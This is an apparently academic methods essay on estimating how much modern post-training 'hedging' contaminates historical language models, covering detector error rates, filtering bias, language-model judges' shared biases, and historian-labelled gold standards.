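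This could happen in several likely comparisons. If balanced writing was more common in the later sources, the versions of Ranke-4B with later cutoffs would appear more contaminated. The surplus balance that a model can learn from period encyclopaedias would have the same effect. If that surplus raised the share of balanced answers from 30% to 60% in an uncontaminated model, the apparent contamination rate would rise from 9% to 18%.

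Differences in period balance can also make the less contaminated of two models look worse. Suppose 5% of the first model's answers are contaminated, and half of its clean answers are balanced. The second model has a true rate of 12%, but only a tenth of its clean answers are balanced. With a sensitivity of 80% and the same 30% of balanced clean answers flagged, the apparent rates are about 18% for the first model and 12% for the second.

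Sensitivity can also vary between models. A restricted training vocabulary like TypewriterLM's would tend to turn any hedging that got through into disguised hedging. Suppose two models each have a true rate of 20%. One hedges in modern phrases, and the detector catches 80% of its hedges. The other has learned only period words, and the detector catches 30%. With a specificity of 90% for both, the apparent rates are 24% and 14%. A developer could therefore lower the apparent rate by restricting the vocabulary, without reducing the hedging.

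No one has published a detector's error rates on hedging for two historical models, but on other tasks, judges' error rates do vary with the model being judged. Fiedler had language models judge whether answers to exam questions were correct. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. For another judge, Gemma 4 31B, the figures were 0.18 and 0.53. On mathematics questions, the accuracy of the two answering models differed by 0.3 percentage points, but Mistral Large's raw judgements gave a difference of 4.6 points and favoured the less accurate one. Fiedler could detect this error because the questions had answer keys.

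Rates from different studies are also hard to compare because each study may use its own judge. Kocur asked five modern language models to decide which of 301 passages from his Polish models expressed prejudice. Given a written definition, they flagged between 6.3% and 39.9% of the passages. He revised the definition between two runs, but no judge's rate moved by more than 1.7 points, so the choice of judge mattered far more than the wording of the instructions. Judging prejudice is different from judging hedging, though probably not easier, and a historian who found a 6% rate for one model and a 40% rate for another would need to know whether the same judge produced both.

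### After filtering

Researchers may also use a detector as a filter and delete whatever it flags, either to clean a set of answers before analysing them or to prepare training data for another model. In the 1,000-answer example, the filter deletes 170 answers and keeps 830:

| Type of answer | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Trained hedging | 100 (10%) | 20 (2.4%) |
| Period balance | 300 (30%) | 210 (25.3%) |
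| Neither | 600 (60%) | 600 (72.3%) |

The filter has cut trained hedging by four fifths, but it deleted 90 good answers along with 80 bad ones. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on what the answers are for.

In this example, the best estimate of how often writers of the period gave both sides is 33%, the share of two-sided answers among the 900 uncontaminated ones. Before filtering, 400 of the 1,000 answers are two-sided in some way, so a historian who counts them all gets 40%. After filtering, 230 of the remaining 830 are two-sided, which is 28%. Filtering therefore replaces a 7-point overestimate with a 6-point underestimate, and a historian using the filtered set would conclude that writers were more decided than they were.

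Filtering may also affect some period writers more than others. The detector flags the balanced answers that most resemble a chatbot's, so answers modelled on encyclopaedias and judges' summings-up are more likely to be removed than those modelled on essays with a firm conclusion. Suppose 100 of the 300 balanced answers are written like encyclopaedia entries, and the detector flags 70 of these and 20 of the rest. Removing the flagged answers reduces the encyclopaedic share of the balanced answers from 33% to 14%.

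If the historian runs the same detector again on the 830 remaining answers, it flags nothing, because it passed all of them the first time. This assumes that it gives the same answer the same label each time, which a language model may not do. The measured contamination rate is then zero, although 20 contaminated answers remain. These are the ones that looked most like period writing, so a human reader would also find them hard to spot.

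The error rates measured before filtering are no use for this check. With a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 90% and a true rate of 2.4%, the formula predicts an apparent rate of about 12%. The detector instead reports zero because the only contaminated answers left after filtering are those it could not detect, so its sensitivity on them is zero.

Filtering leaves far more than twenty contaminated answers in the heavily contaminated set, where the detector missed half of the 400 hedged answers. It removes 260 answers and leaves 740, of which 200 (27%) are contaminated. That is slightly above the 26% that the detector reported before filtering. A historian who trusted the detector's rate of zero after filtering would read all 200 as evidence of past opinion. If the hedges were concentrated on subjects that are controversial now, such as race or the position of women, the past would look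 most moderate on the questions where historians might expect it to differ most from the present.

Kocur ran into a version of this problem with leaked text. He built a corpus of about 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918 and excluded documents that contained clear signs of a later date, such as the words for "Hitler" or "Gestapo". Those signs had a count of zero in the cleaned corpus. But when he read one library's catalogue records after training, he found 90 documents that were certainly later. They included 11 volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s, which got in because the library's labels gave the epoch of the work instead of the date of the translation. The 90 documents make up only 0.04% of the corpus by size, but counting the excluded words could not have revealed them.

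An earlier step in his cleaning had also removed some of the evidence. It dropped lines with too few alphabetic words, mostly scanning errors and tables. In the documents he could check, those lines made up about 10% of the total but contained 47% of the four-digit numbers between 1919 and 2029. His audit for later dates could count only the numbers that remained.

Kocur also shows that finding no modern words in a model's output does not mean the model has never seen modern text. He gave Bielik, a Polish language model trained on modern text, a heading that presented the text as a 1905 newspaper, and generated 64 passages. None contained any of the modern words on his list.

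One remedy is to check the result against something the filter did not use. Kocur tested his largest model on 14 later words that were not used in the filtering, including "penicillin", "radar" and "helicopter". They were about as improbable under the model as the words he had filtered on (4.00 bits per byte of text against 3.95), which suggests that the filter had done more than remove the words on its list. For hedging, the equivalent would be a second detector that relies on different cues. It would help only if it caught hedges that the filter missed.

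### What text filters have removed elsewhere

No published study has filtered a historical model's answers for hedging and measured what the filtering removed. The closest evidence is about filters that remove offensive or poor-quality text from web data before pretraining.

In 2021, Dodge and colleagues found that the block list used to filter C4, a large collection of web pages, disproportionately removed text in African American English and inoffensive writing by and about gay people. Filtering with the list discarded any page containing a listed word, whatever the context. In 2022, Gururangan and colleagues found that a "quality" filter modelled on the one for GPT-3 gave higher scores to American school newspapers from wealthier and more urban areas. These results could arise without anyone intending them, because the filters relied on features of language that some groups of writers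 use more than others.

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, counted what the block list removed from C4. The list reduced the whole collection from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of about 8%. It also reduced the documents that an automatic classifier labelled as African American Language from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%. When native speakers checked a sample, they found identifiable features of the variety in fewer than half of the texts, and many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names. The 37% is therefore the loss among documents the classifier picked out, and may not be the true loss of African American Language.

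The block list also changed the mix of features in the remaining text. Sentences that omit the verb "to be", as in "he running", were the variety's most common feature in the unfiltered text but were much less prominent after filtering. A linguist who studied only the filtered collection would misjudge how people write. Similarly, a filter for hedging could change which forms of period balance seem typical.

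Newer filters have the same problem. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters, and 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English of white Americans.

A filter can delete a great deal of harmless writing from one group and still let through much of what it was meant to stop, as the block list did. Of the texts in African American Language that it let through, annotators judged 28.9% inappropriate for a language model to produce. Many contained a blocked word disguised by a changed spelling or a few asterisks, which is similar to disguised hedging but cruder. The annotators agreed only slightly about what was inappropriate, so the exact share is doubtful, though the presence of disguised spellings is not.

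Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four such filters and three "guardrails", which are models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, C4's block list flagged 61% of those mentioning women and 47% of those mentioning men, and 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. The three guardrails showed the same pattern, although companies and researchers on three continents had made them. Detectors may share a bias, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

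Two people then read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. Stranisci and colleagues deliberately included extra sentences on which the systems disagreed, so this figure is not a false-alarm rate for ordinary text. In 54 cases, the readers wanted to keep a sentence because removing it would lose a political viewpoint. One was a hostile claim about the Democratic Party and asylum seekers that all three guardrails had marked as unsafe.

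All of this evidence concerns modern text, and none of the filters looked for hedging, so the percentages can't be carried over to historical models. A hedging detector would still lose genuine text in the same way, because it also has to rely on features that some genuine writers share.

### Prejudice, moderation and caricature

Kocur argues against suppressing what a historical model has learned from its period, even when it is offensive. His Polish models can produce antisemitic passages in the style of the newspapers they learned from. He sees this as evidence that the model has learned its sources without sanitising them, and thinks suppressing it would "compromise the artefact's value" for historical research. But he recommends against any public chat version without a filtering layer and a visible explanation.

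His argument is about prejudice, and it applies only partly to hedging. The models he released are base models, so their prejudice comes from Polish print, not from a modern judge. Trained hedging does come from a modern judge, so the historian would lose nothing from the period if a perfect filter deleted it. The argument does apply to the 90 balanced answers that the imperfect filter deletes in the 1,000-answer example, because they are as much a part of the record as the prejudice is.

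In fact a hedging filter may make prejudice more prominent. If a model gives ten answers on immigration, six hostile and four that weigh both sides, and the filter removes two of the four, the hostile share rises from 60% to 75%. Nobody has added a hostile word, and each remaining answer could be authentic. But the set now describes a harsher public than the sources did. (If the two deleted answers were trained hedging, the 75% would be the better figure, and the filter would have done its job.)

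Underwood and colleagues noticed a similar exaggeration in modern models that imitate the past. In the answers they read, the strongest commercial models tended to overplay the ways historical prose departs from present-day norms. Characters in nineteenth-century novels say "thee" and "thou" where they would not have, and women become exaggeratedly pious. Underwood and colleagues gave no count of these cases and did not test filtering, and the models they described had learned from the modern web.

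Still, a filter for hedging could push a set of answers towards the same caricature, because it removes the material in which period writers sound most like a modern assistant. A reader who expects Victorians to be dogmatic might even find the filtered answers more convincing, and take that as a sign that the filter had worked.

The damage is easier to undo if researchers label the flagged answers and keep them. Kocur's pipeline records each document it rejects because of content, along with the settings it used, so that he can restore documents if he later loosens a rule. A historian with a similar record could count the two-sided answers with and without the flagged ones, which would give 40% and 28% in the 1,000-answer example. The true figure lies between the two in that example, but it may not in others. If the detector misses half of 400 hedged answers, both counts can be too high.

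## Measuring a detector's errors on texts of known origin

The sensitivities and specificities so far were illustrations. Measuring real ones takes texts with known labels, and for some texts the label follows from the origin, without a historian's judgment. A passage printed in 1890 cannot contain hedging from modern post-training, however evasive it is, so a detector that flags it has raised a false alarm. A hedged answer from a modern chatbot is still trained hedging after someone has rewritten it in Victorian English, so a detector that passes it has missed a real case of contamination.

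Medical researchers sometimes evaluate diagnostic tests this way, measuring sensitivity in people with confirmed disease and specificity in a separate group without it. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016) describe this design in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*. They used it to evaluate hearing screening at school entry because the condition was so rare. But they note that experts advise against it beyond a first evaluation, because of a bias that could also affect tests on hedging.

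### Building the two sets

To count false alarms, a researcher can collect passages printed before the model's cutoff that answer the questions in the fixed list of prompts. The edition matters, since a reprint may have a modern introduction or notes.

Famous passages are a poor choice if the detector is a language model, because it may have memorised Mill, for example, and date a passage from memory rather than from its argument. Underwood and colleagues rejected well-known authors when they chose sources for *Chronologic*, then checked for memorisation in 16 of the remaining books. They blanked out 60 obscure names and had four modern models try to fill them in. All 240 attempts failed.

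The researcher then runs the detector and counts the flags separately for each genre and decade. Here are invented results for one decade:

| Genre | Passages | Flagged | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia articles | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Review essays | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| Campaign pamphlets | 200 | 6 | 3% |
| All | 600 | 96 | 16% |

The last row gives a specificity of 84%. But a model that learned to chat from reference books might write 70% of its answers like encyclopaedia articles, 20% like review essays and 10% like pamphlets. With those weights, the false-alarm rate is 0.7 × 30% + 0.2 × 15% + 0.1 × 3%, or about 24%, so the specificity falls to 76%.

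This kind of variation is common in medicine, where it is called a spectrum effect. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, studied the cervical smears of 1,781 women and found that the test's sensitivity or specificity varied with factors including age and study setting.

Splitting the sample by genre and decade takes a lot of passages. The 30% for encyclopaedias has a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 37%, even if all 200 passages come from different authors. With 200 passages for each combination, three genres and six decades would need 3,600. That is feasible because labelling the passages takes no work beyond checking their dates.

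To count misses, the researcher puts the same questions to modern assistants and keeps the answers that hedge. Someone then rewrites them in period style. An assistant's sentence "There are valid arguments on both sides, and the right choice depends on individual circumstances" might become:

> Weighty reasons are advanced by either party, and each household must be guided by its own situation.

(Both versions are invented.) A reader should check that the rewriting kept the hedge, and doesn't need to know the period to do so. The detector's sensitivity on this set is the share of these answers that it flags.

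### Why the error rates may not carry over

Medical researchers worry about spectrum bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that when researchers recruit patients and healthy controls separately, the patients tend to be "the sickest of the sick" and the controls the healthiest of the healthy, so the test looks better than it would in a clinic with many doubtful cases. The paper cites a review of 184 diagnostic studies by Lijmer and colleagues, in which such designs tended to overestimate a test's performance threefold.

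Police officers trained to recognise drug use offer a closer parallel to hedging. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* describes a laboratory experiment in which people received different doses of the same drug. The officers were worse at spotting the lower dose for every drug tested at more than one dose, but the experiment's headline accuracy figure came from people on high doses.

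Rewritten chatbot answers may be the high dose. A researcher who sets out to collect hedged answers will probably pick obvious ones, whereas a historical model may have learned only to add a qualifying clause. One way to check is to grade the strength of the hedging. *Jagged Judges* (2026) has a ready-made scale for language-model judges, from 1 (no hedging) to 5 (so many caveats that the position is hard to make out). Suppose a detector's success depends on the grade like this:

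| Strength of hedging | Share the detector catches | Share of the rewritten test set | Share of the model's real trained hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, minimal | 20% | 0% | 40% |
| 3, moderate | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| 4, substantial | 80% | 30% | 20% |
| 5, extreme | 95% | 60% | 10% |

In this invented case, the detector's sensitivity is 86% on the test set and 48.5% on the model's own answers. Reporting sensitivity for each grade would at least show the problem, but nobody knows the values in the last column in advance.

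Specificity measured on printed prose could be too high or too low for chat answers, because the two differ in length, layout and the way they address the reader. A passage cut from the middle of a long essay may lack the conclusion, so it looks more evasive than the author was and adds false alarms. Conversely, a detector that has learned to associate the chatbot format with hedging would rarely flag an essay but might flag many clean chat answers. Free-form answers from a historical base model would help, since they are machine-written but come from a model with no post-training to contaminate it.

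If a modern model does the rewriting, the detector may also be reacting to that model's prose. Having the same model paraphrase some firmly one-sided period passages, without changing their argument, would test this. If the detector flags those paraphrases nearly as often as the rewritten hedges, it is reacting to the model's prose.

Spectrum bias doesn't always make a large difference. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, a review of a laboratory test, dropped the four studies with separately recruited controls and found no material change. But sensitivity in the remaining five studies was 80%, with a confidence interval from 59% to 92%, so a moderate bias could have gone unnoticed. No such comparison exists for hedging detectors.

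### What *Chronologic*'s instruments measure

*Chronologic* comes closest to known-origin testing for historical models, with an authenticity classifier trained on texts of known origin. Underwood and colleagues collected 29,000 human-written passages from the period and had a range of models, including Talkie, produce imitations by paraphrasing real passages, filling gaps in them, continuing them, or writing new ones to a description. They removed punctuation that might give away the source and matched the lengths of both sets to the benchmark's answers. The classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small language model DeBERTa, was right 88.1% of the time on passages it had not seen, and 90.1% when the imitations came from models left out of its training.

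They don't use its verdicts directly. They compare each answer with authentic passages of similar length, published within ten years of the date that the question targets, and record its percentile for apparent authenticity. If a model's answers were indistinguishable from real prose, their percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100. The score measures how far they are from that:

score = 100 × (1 − max(0, W − W₀) / (0.5 − W₀))

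W is the distance between the observed percentiles (written as fractions) and an even spread, and W₀ is the average distance for samples of genuine passages of the same size. If every answer looks less authentic than every genuine passage, W is 0.5 and the score is 0. If W is no larger than W₀, the score is 100.

This matching would also help measure hedging. A researcher could score each answer for balance and find its percentile among real passages of the same date, length and genre. A model whose answers clustered near the 90th percentile would be giving both sides more often than writers of its period typically did, whatever the cause.

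The authenticity score cannot serve as a measure of hedging. Talkie's base version has had no post-training, so none of its answers can be contaminated in the sense used here, yet it scores only 32.6. Trained hedging cannot explain that low score. The score is also easy to raise. When Underwood and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 340 examples built from period books, its authenticity score rose from 11.9 to 88.4, while its score for filling gaps in period texts fell from 65.6 to 38.9. They advise against giving the authenticity score much weight.

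*Chronologic* also reports error rates for a language-model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. On 520 of the simpler questions, the judge compares a model's answer with a real period answer, without being told which is which, and the model passes if its answer is at least as good. When the researchers gave the judge known wrong answers, it failed to reject them 2.7% of the time. To estimate how often it rejects good answers, they used 72 questions with two genuine answers, where the judge should have declared a tie, and counted any preference as a mistake. They then halved the rate to 4.2%, because only half of such mistakes would count against a model.

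The 2.7% is partly a result of selection, because any question on which the judge failed more than a quarter of the time was scored by a different method. That is sensible for a benchmark, but a researcher studying hedging can't set aside the questions that are hard to judge. The judge was also told to assess factual accuracy and relevance rather than hedging, and the test left out wrong answers whose only fault was style. An evasive answer with correct facts might therefore pass without affecting either error rate.

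Claude Sonnet 5 ranks answers in pairs for the harder questions, including all those that ask for a passage of period prose. The researchers checked it against human readers. It ranks answers by how well they fit the social context as a whole, so excessive balance could lower an answer's rank, as could a British term in an American text.

### Judges that share the habit

A language model is the most convenient detector, but it has undergone the kind of training that causes the contamination. Whether that matters depends on what it has to detect.

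Modern judges can detect open two-sidedness quite well. In *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, Javed, Yanni and colleagues (2025) asked chatbots whether various peoples should have particular human rights, and counted an answer as hedged if it mentioned an opposing view. Two of the researchers labelled 40 answers from each of seven models, then used those labels to write instructions for a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It agreed with them more than 90% of the time, though this figure may be a little optimistic if they measured it on the same labels. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) found that language models grading job interviews gave hedged answers an average score of 2.610 and confident ones 3.276, so they evidently respond to hedging even when not asked to look for it.

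Neither result is about where the hedging came from. The rule that Javed and colleagues used excludes answers that raise an opposing view only to refute it, so it would not count a good deal of Victorian argument as hedging. But it includes answers that mention an opposing view and play it down, so an engineer who concedes that rifled guns have some advantage before arguing for the older kind would probably count as hedging. That may be the right label for an answer about human rights today, but it would be a false positive in a contamination estimate.

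Instructions to look for modernity have the opposite weakness. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) gives a judge a checklist of contemporary markers: calling oneself an AI, treating smartphones as familiar, giving a recent date as the present, or citing current events. The checklist does not include balance, and disguised hedging would pass. The judge must also decide whether the answer speaks from inside a past era, but a cautious Victorian persona could meet that test too.

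Judges are poor at identifying a text's source, even when the source is a model trained on their own answers. In *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained smaller "student" models on those answers. When asked whether an answer came from its own student, each judge was right between 41% and 53% of the time, which is about chance. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models asked which of ten models wrote a text were right about 10% of the time, also chance.

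Yet the judges in *Preference Leakage* still favoured their own students. Li and colleagues measured how far the win rate each judge gave its own student exceeded the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. With GPT-4o and Gemini as the judges, and students built on the same small base model, the excess was 23.6%. For GPT-4o and Llama it was about zero. Surface style explains only part of the bias, since rewriting the answers to remove stylistic habits in a later test reduced it for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. A period style might therefore keep a judge from identifying an answer's origin without removing the features the judge favours.

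This matters for Talkie because the judge in its preference training, a Claude model, is also *Chronologic*'s pass/fail judge. Underwood and colleagues say they would need another judge to evaluate Anthropic's models. Talkie is not an Anthropic model, but its training used both Claude's ratings and Claude's side of conversations. In *Preference Leakage*, training on a judge's preferences produced a much smaller bias (5.2%) than training on its answers (23.6%). How much Claude's role in training raises Talkie's scores, if at all, is unknown.

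A judge may prefer familiar answers without mislabelling them. The closest evidence on labels is *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in which judges marked whether answers met specific requirements that a program could also check. When an answer failed a requirement, a judge could be more than 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if the judge or a model from the same family had written it. If judges make such errors when the correct label is a matter of fact, they may well make them when judging whether an answer evades the issue. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found a similar bias on medical questions with model names hidden, and describes it as an affinity for the model's own output rather than recognition of it.

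In *Chronologic*, Underwood and colleagues report a more encouraging result. They asked each model to choose between the genuine answer and one it had written that had scored below 0.5. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying, picked the genuine answer 71% to 84% of the time. In an informal trial, Claude Opus 5 sorted four descriptions of sleeves, two of them from an American ladies' magazine of 1871, and correctly identified both fakes. It objected that the machine-written one named no fabric and ended with an empty compliment about a "light and graceful effect". So a modern model can detect at least some modern habits, especially when it can compare the text with real period prose. A hedging judge would probably do better if it saw a period passage on the same question with each answer.

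Adding judges from other companies helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. For n judges with average correlation ρ, the equivalent number of independent judges is

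n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which here is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Smaller open models shared far fewer errors with the leading ones (a correlation of 0.07), though they were also less accurate.

*HALTT* (2026), which traces hateful words through time, rejected a fully automatic judge, partly because it would have needed too much computing and partly because modern models tend to treat words that are offensive now as if they had always been. Hedging might call for the same caution, but texts of known origin make it possible to test a judge before rejecting it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends checking each pairing of judge and model against known answers, since a judge's errors depend on which model's output it is judging. For Talkie, that means including hedges written by Claude among the known positives and reporting the misses on those separately.

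### Comparing a tuned model with its own base version

Another approach doesn't require determining the origin of each answer. The researcher gives the same prompts to a historical model before and after post-training and counts the two-sided answers in each set. Both versions share the same pretraining, so any difference beyond chance comes from post-training. The detector only has to recognise balance, which modern judges do fairly well.

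Suppose 30% of answers are balanced before tuning and 40% after. The excess is 10 points. With 500 answers from each model, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 16 points, so the rise is probably real. It's tempting to report a contamination rate of 10%, but that assumes that tuning left the original 30% alone. Tuning may have replaced some period balance with trained hedging, or made some balanced answers one-sided. Here are three invented ways for 100 prompts to produce the same totals:

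| Before tuning → after tuning | Only additions | Additions and replacements | Additions and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period balance → period balance | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Period balance → trained hedging | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Period balance → one-sided | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| One-sided → trained hedging | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| One-sided → one-sided | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Balanced after tuning | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Contamination rate | 10% | 30% | 20% |

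Epidemiologists have the same difficulty in attributing disease to a cause. In 1988 Greenland and Robins distinguished excess cases from etiologic ones. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* defines an etiologic case as a sick person whose exposure was a cause of the disease, and an excess case as one who would not have fallen ill during the study without the exposure. Every excess case is etiologic, but a worker whose asthma came from an allergen at work, and who would have developed it slightly later in the study anyway, is only an etiologic case. According to *Causal models in epidemiology*, Greenland and Robins showed that standard methods generally underestimate the etiologic share by an unknown amount.

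The 20 replaced answers in the middle column are like that worker. Post-training produced their hedging, but the base model would have given both sides anyway. The analogy is loose, because Greenland and Robins were concerned with when a disease begins and an answer has no such date. But here too, the totals alone don't determine the contamination rate. It could be anything from 10%, if tuning only added hedges, to 40%, if every balanced answer after tuning is trained hedging. The 10% minimum holds only if the period material used in post-training added no balance of its own. If training on Victorian encyclopaedias made the model give both sides more often, the true rate could be zero.

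Matching answers prompt by prompt does not resolve this, because models' answers are partly random. A model that gives a balanced answer 30% of the time will disagree with itself on 42% of prompts when asked twice (2 × 0.3 × 0.7). Asking each question many times gives a better estimate of how often the model's answer to it is balanced. If balance rises on abortion and falls on bimetallism, tuning has changed the answers more than the net figure indicates, and the pattern suggests the influence of modern preferences.

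The base model is also an imperfect control, because post-training changes much more than hedging. Talkie's two versions have almost the same authenticity score on *Chronologic*, but the tuned one is much better at writing what the question asks for (32.9 against 12.6, with non-overlapping 95% intervals). If the base model's output drifts to another question, it is neither a balanced answer nor a one-sided one.

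Suppose the base model gives usable answers to 50 of 100 questions, and 15 of those answers are balanced. That is 30% of the usable answers, or 15% of all the questions. If 40% of a tuned model's answers are balanced, the excess is 10 points by the first measure and 25 by the second. The 10-point figure may also be misleading, because the questions the base model can answer may be the ones its sources discussed most, and perhaps most even-handedly.

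Prompts can be adapted to the base model, for example by presenting the question as the heading of an encyclopaedia article. That would produce more usable answers, but it would also lead the model to write like an encyclopaedia. Both versions should get the same heading, and the result would hold only for answers in that style.

Instead of having the model write freely, a researcher could take two genuine period answers to the same question, one balanced and one firm, and measure the probability the model assigns to each before and after tuning. If tuning consistently raises the probability of the balanced answer relative to the firm one, it has shifted the model towards balance. Base models do well when scored this way. However, the method measures a change in preference, which doesn't translate directly into a share of balanced answers.

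The best control would be a model that can chat but was tuned without a modern judge. None of the models listed on talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page qualifies. TypewriterLM's tuned version comes closer, but Luo and colleagues used a language model to select its training answers, and its pretraining differs from Talkie's. A better control would be the version of Talkie suggested earlier, trained on period manuals alone. It would write usable answers with whatever balance the manuals teach, so any further rise in balance in the fully tuned version would come from the later stages that used Claude. The comparison would still measure only the excess, not how many period-balanced answers those stages had replaced.

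## Building gold labels with historians

Testing a detector on texts of known origin doesn't measure how well it does on a historical model's own answers. Those answers come without labels, so someone has to read and label them, and historians are the natural choice.

A historian can judge whether a passage is plausible for its date, genre and speaker. Take an invented answer on free silver, the proposal for unlimited silver coinage that dominated the American election of 1896:

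> The friends of silver hold that it will raise prices and relieve the farmer. Its opponents reply that it will drive gold from the country. Both opinions have able advocates.

This would be unremarkable in an encyclopaedia of 1896, and a historian could confidently call it bizarre in a speech by a silver candidate. But no historian could tell from these three sentences whether the model learned to write them from an encyclopaedia or from a modern judge's ratings.

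An answer can fit its period and still be disguised hedging, and it can be out of place for reasons unrelated to post-training, such as containing a leaked fact or straying from the question. Historians can supply gold labels for "out of place in the period". Using these as gold labels for contamination assumes that the out-of-place answers and the contaminated ones are mostly the same.

### Judging one passage at a time

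We found no published study in which historians labelled a historical model's answers for hedging. The closest work is a pair of experiments in the 2025 paper on anachronism by Underwood and colleagues. They chose 250 passages from books of 1905 to 1914 on subjects that people now understand quite differently, such as an encyclopaedia entry on Alsace, which then belonged to Germany, and a passage on beri-beri, which writers of the time often blamed on a fungus. They wrote a question for each passage and collected answers from GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and versions of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on the other passages.

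In the first experiment, three experts each read 120 answers and labelled them as either plausible for a writer in 1914 or perceptibly anachronistic. After a practice round and a discussion, they agreed 79.4% of the time. All of them found the task quite difficult, and they often had to research whether an answer matched the facts as of 1914. They also had to make delicate judgements about attitudes, such as how ethnocentric an answer should be to pass as written in 1914.

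Some of that agreement would have happened by chance. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, and Pe is the agreement expected if each reader gave verdicts at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Averaged over the three models, about 64% of the verdicts were "plausible". Two readers who said "plausible" at random 64% of the time would agree on 0.64² + 0.36², or about 54%, of the answers. With an observed agreement of 0.794, kappa is (0.794 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.55, close to the 0.554 that Underwood and colleagues report and call moderate.

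Kappa falls when the verdicts are lopsided, because readers who nearly always give the same verdict will often agree by accident. Suppose two historians label 100 answers as hedged or not, with these invented results:

| | Even verdicts | Lopsided verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag the answer | 40 | 5 |
| Only the first historian flags it | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second historian flags it | 10 | 10 |
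| Neither flags it | 40 | 75 |
| Observed agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 74.5% |
| Kappa | 0.60 | 0.22 |

Medical statisticians call this the kappa paradox. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, had three evaluators record whether each of 57 clinical trials had randomised individuals or whole communities. Nearly all had randomised individuals. The evaluators agreed 84% of the time, yet kappa was 0.04. Zec and colleagues recommend another measure, AC1, which calculates chance agreement differently and came to 0.88.

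For hedging, AC1 could overstate agreement. It would be 0.73 for the lopsided column above, where each historian flags 15 answers but they agree on only five. If the flagged answers are the subject of the study, that is poor agreement, and a low kappa rightly reflects it. Similarly, when the evaluators in Zec and colleagues' data classified the design of the trials, kappa was 0.23 and AC1 was 0.78. The researchers say that the evaluators lacked the expertise to recognise the less common designs. Publishing the four counts would be safest, because anyone could calculate either measure from them.

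The experiment also lacked a baseline, because the experts did not judge any genuine passages. They found 48% of GPT-4o-mini's answers plausible, 64% of GPT-4o's and 80% of the fine-tuned model's. The fine-tuned model's answers were as plausible to them as genuine passages if they would have accepted only 80% of those, but noticeably less plausible if they would have accepted 95%.

Experts' baseline accuracy may be surprisingly low. In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a model on texts from 1800 to 1875 and asked two English scholars to sort 20 paragraphs, ten by the model and ten genuine, into human and machine writing. The scholars judged the genuine paragraphs to be machine-written 45% of the time. One dismissed a passage by Trollope as "bad writing mimicking a known cadence". The other rejected a passage by Dickens because he thought the phrase "brick-and-mortar"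 dated from the 1990s, though writers already used it in the nineteenth century. He also accepted a generated paragraph about a country parish because it was boring. The kappa between the two scholars was 0.271.

With only 20 judgements on genuine text, the 45% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26% to 66%. The scholars were also looking for fakes, which probably made them suspicious. Still, this kind of mistake could seriously distort a set of gold labels. If these readers' verdicts had been the gold labels, a detector that correctly flagged none of the genuine passages would appear to have missed several contaminated ones.

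### Judging passages side by side

For their second experiment, Underwood and colleagues ran what they call an intruder test. A new group of experts saw four unlabelled answers to the same question, three from the models and one from a period source, and had to pick the period one. They picked it in 83 of 149 cases, or 56%, where guessing would give 25%. They chose the fine-tuned model's answer 45 times, GPT-4o's 15 times and GPT-4o-mini's 6 times. This result is easier to interpret than the 80% from the first experiment, which had no genuine passage to serve as a baseline.

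*Chronologic* uses the same approach. To check its automated ranking of answers, Underwood and colleagues asked six people to pick the better answer in 90 pairs of model-written answers. Two people read each pair, and they agreed 66.7% of the time. This figure is not comparable to the 79.4% in the earlier study, because the researchers included extra pairs in which the answers had similar scores, giving readers little reason to prefer either. Chance agreement was also about 50%, compared with 54% for the earlier study's single verdicts.

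Underwood and colleagues conclude that people can tell authentic passages from imitations when they see them side by side, but can't necessarily rate a passage on its own. They also tried manual scoring for *Chronologic*, and decided that a single pass-or-fail grade was too crude for 346 of its questions, even with expert judges.

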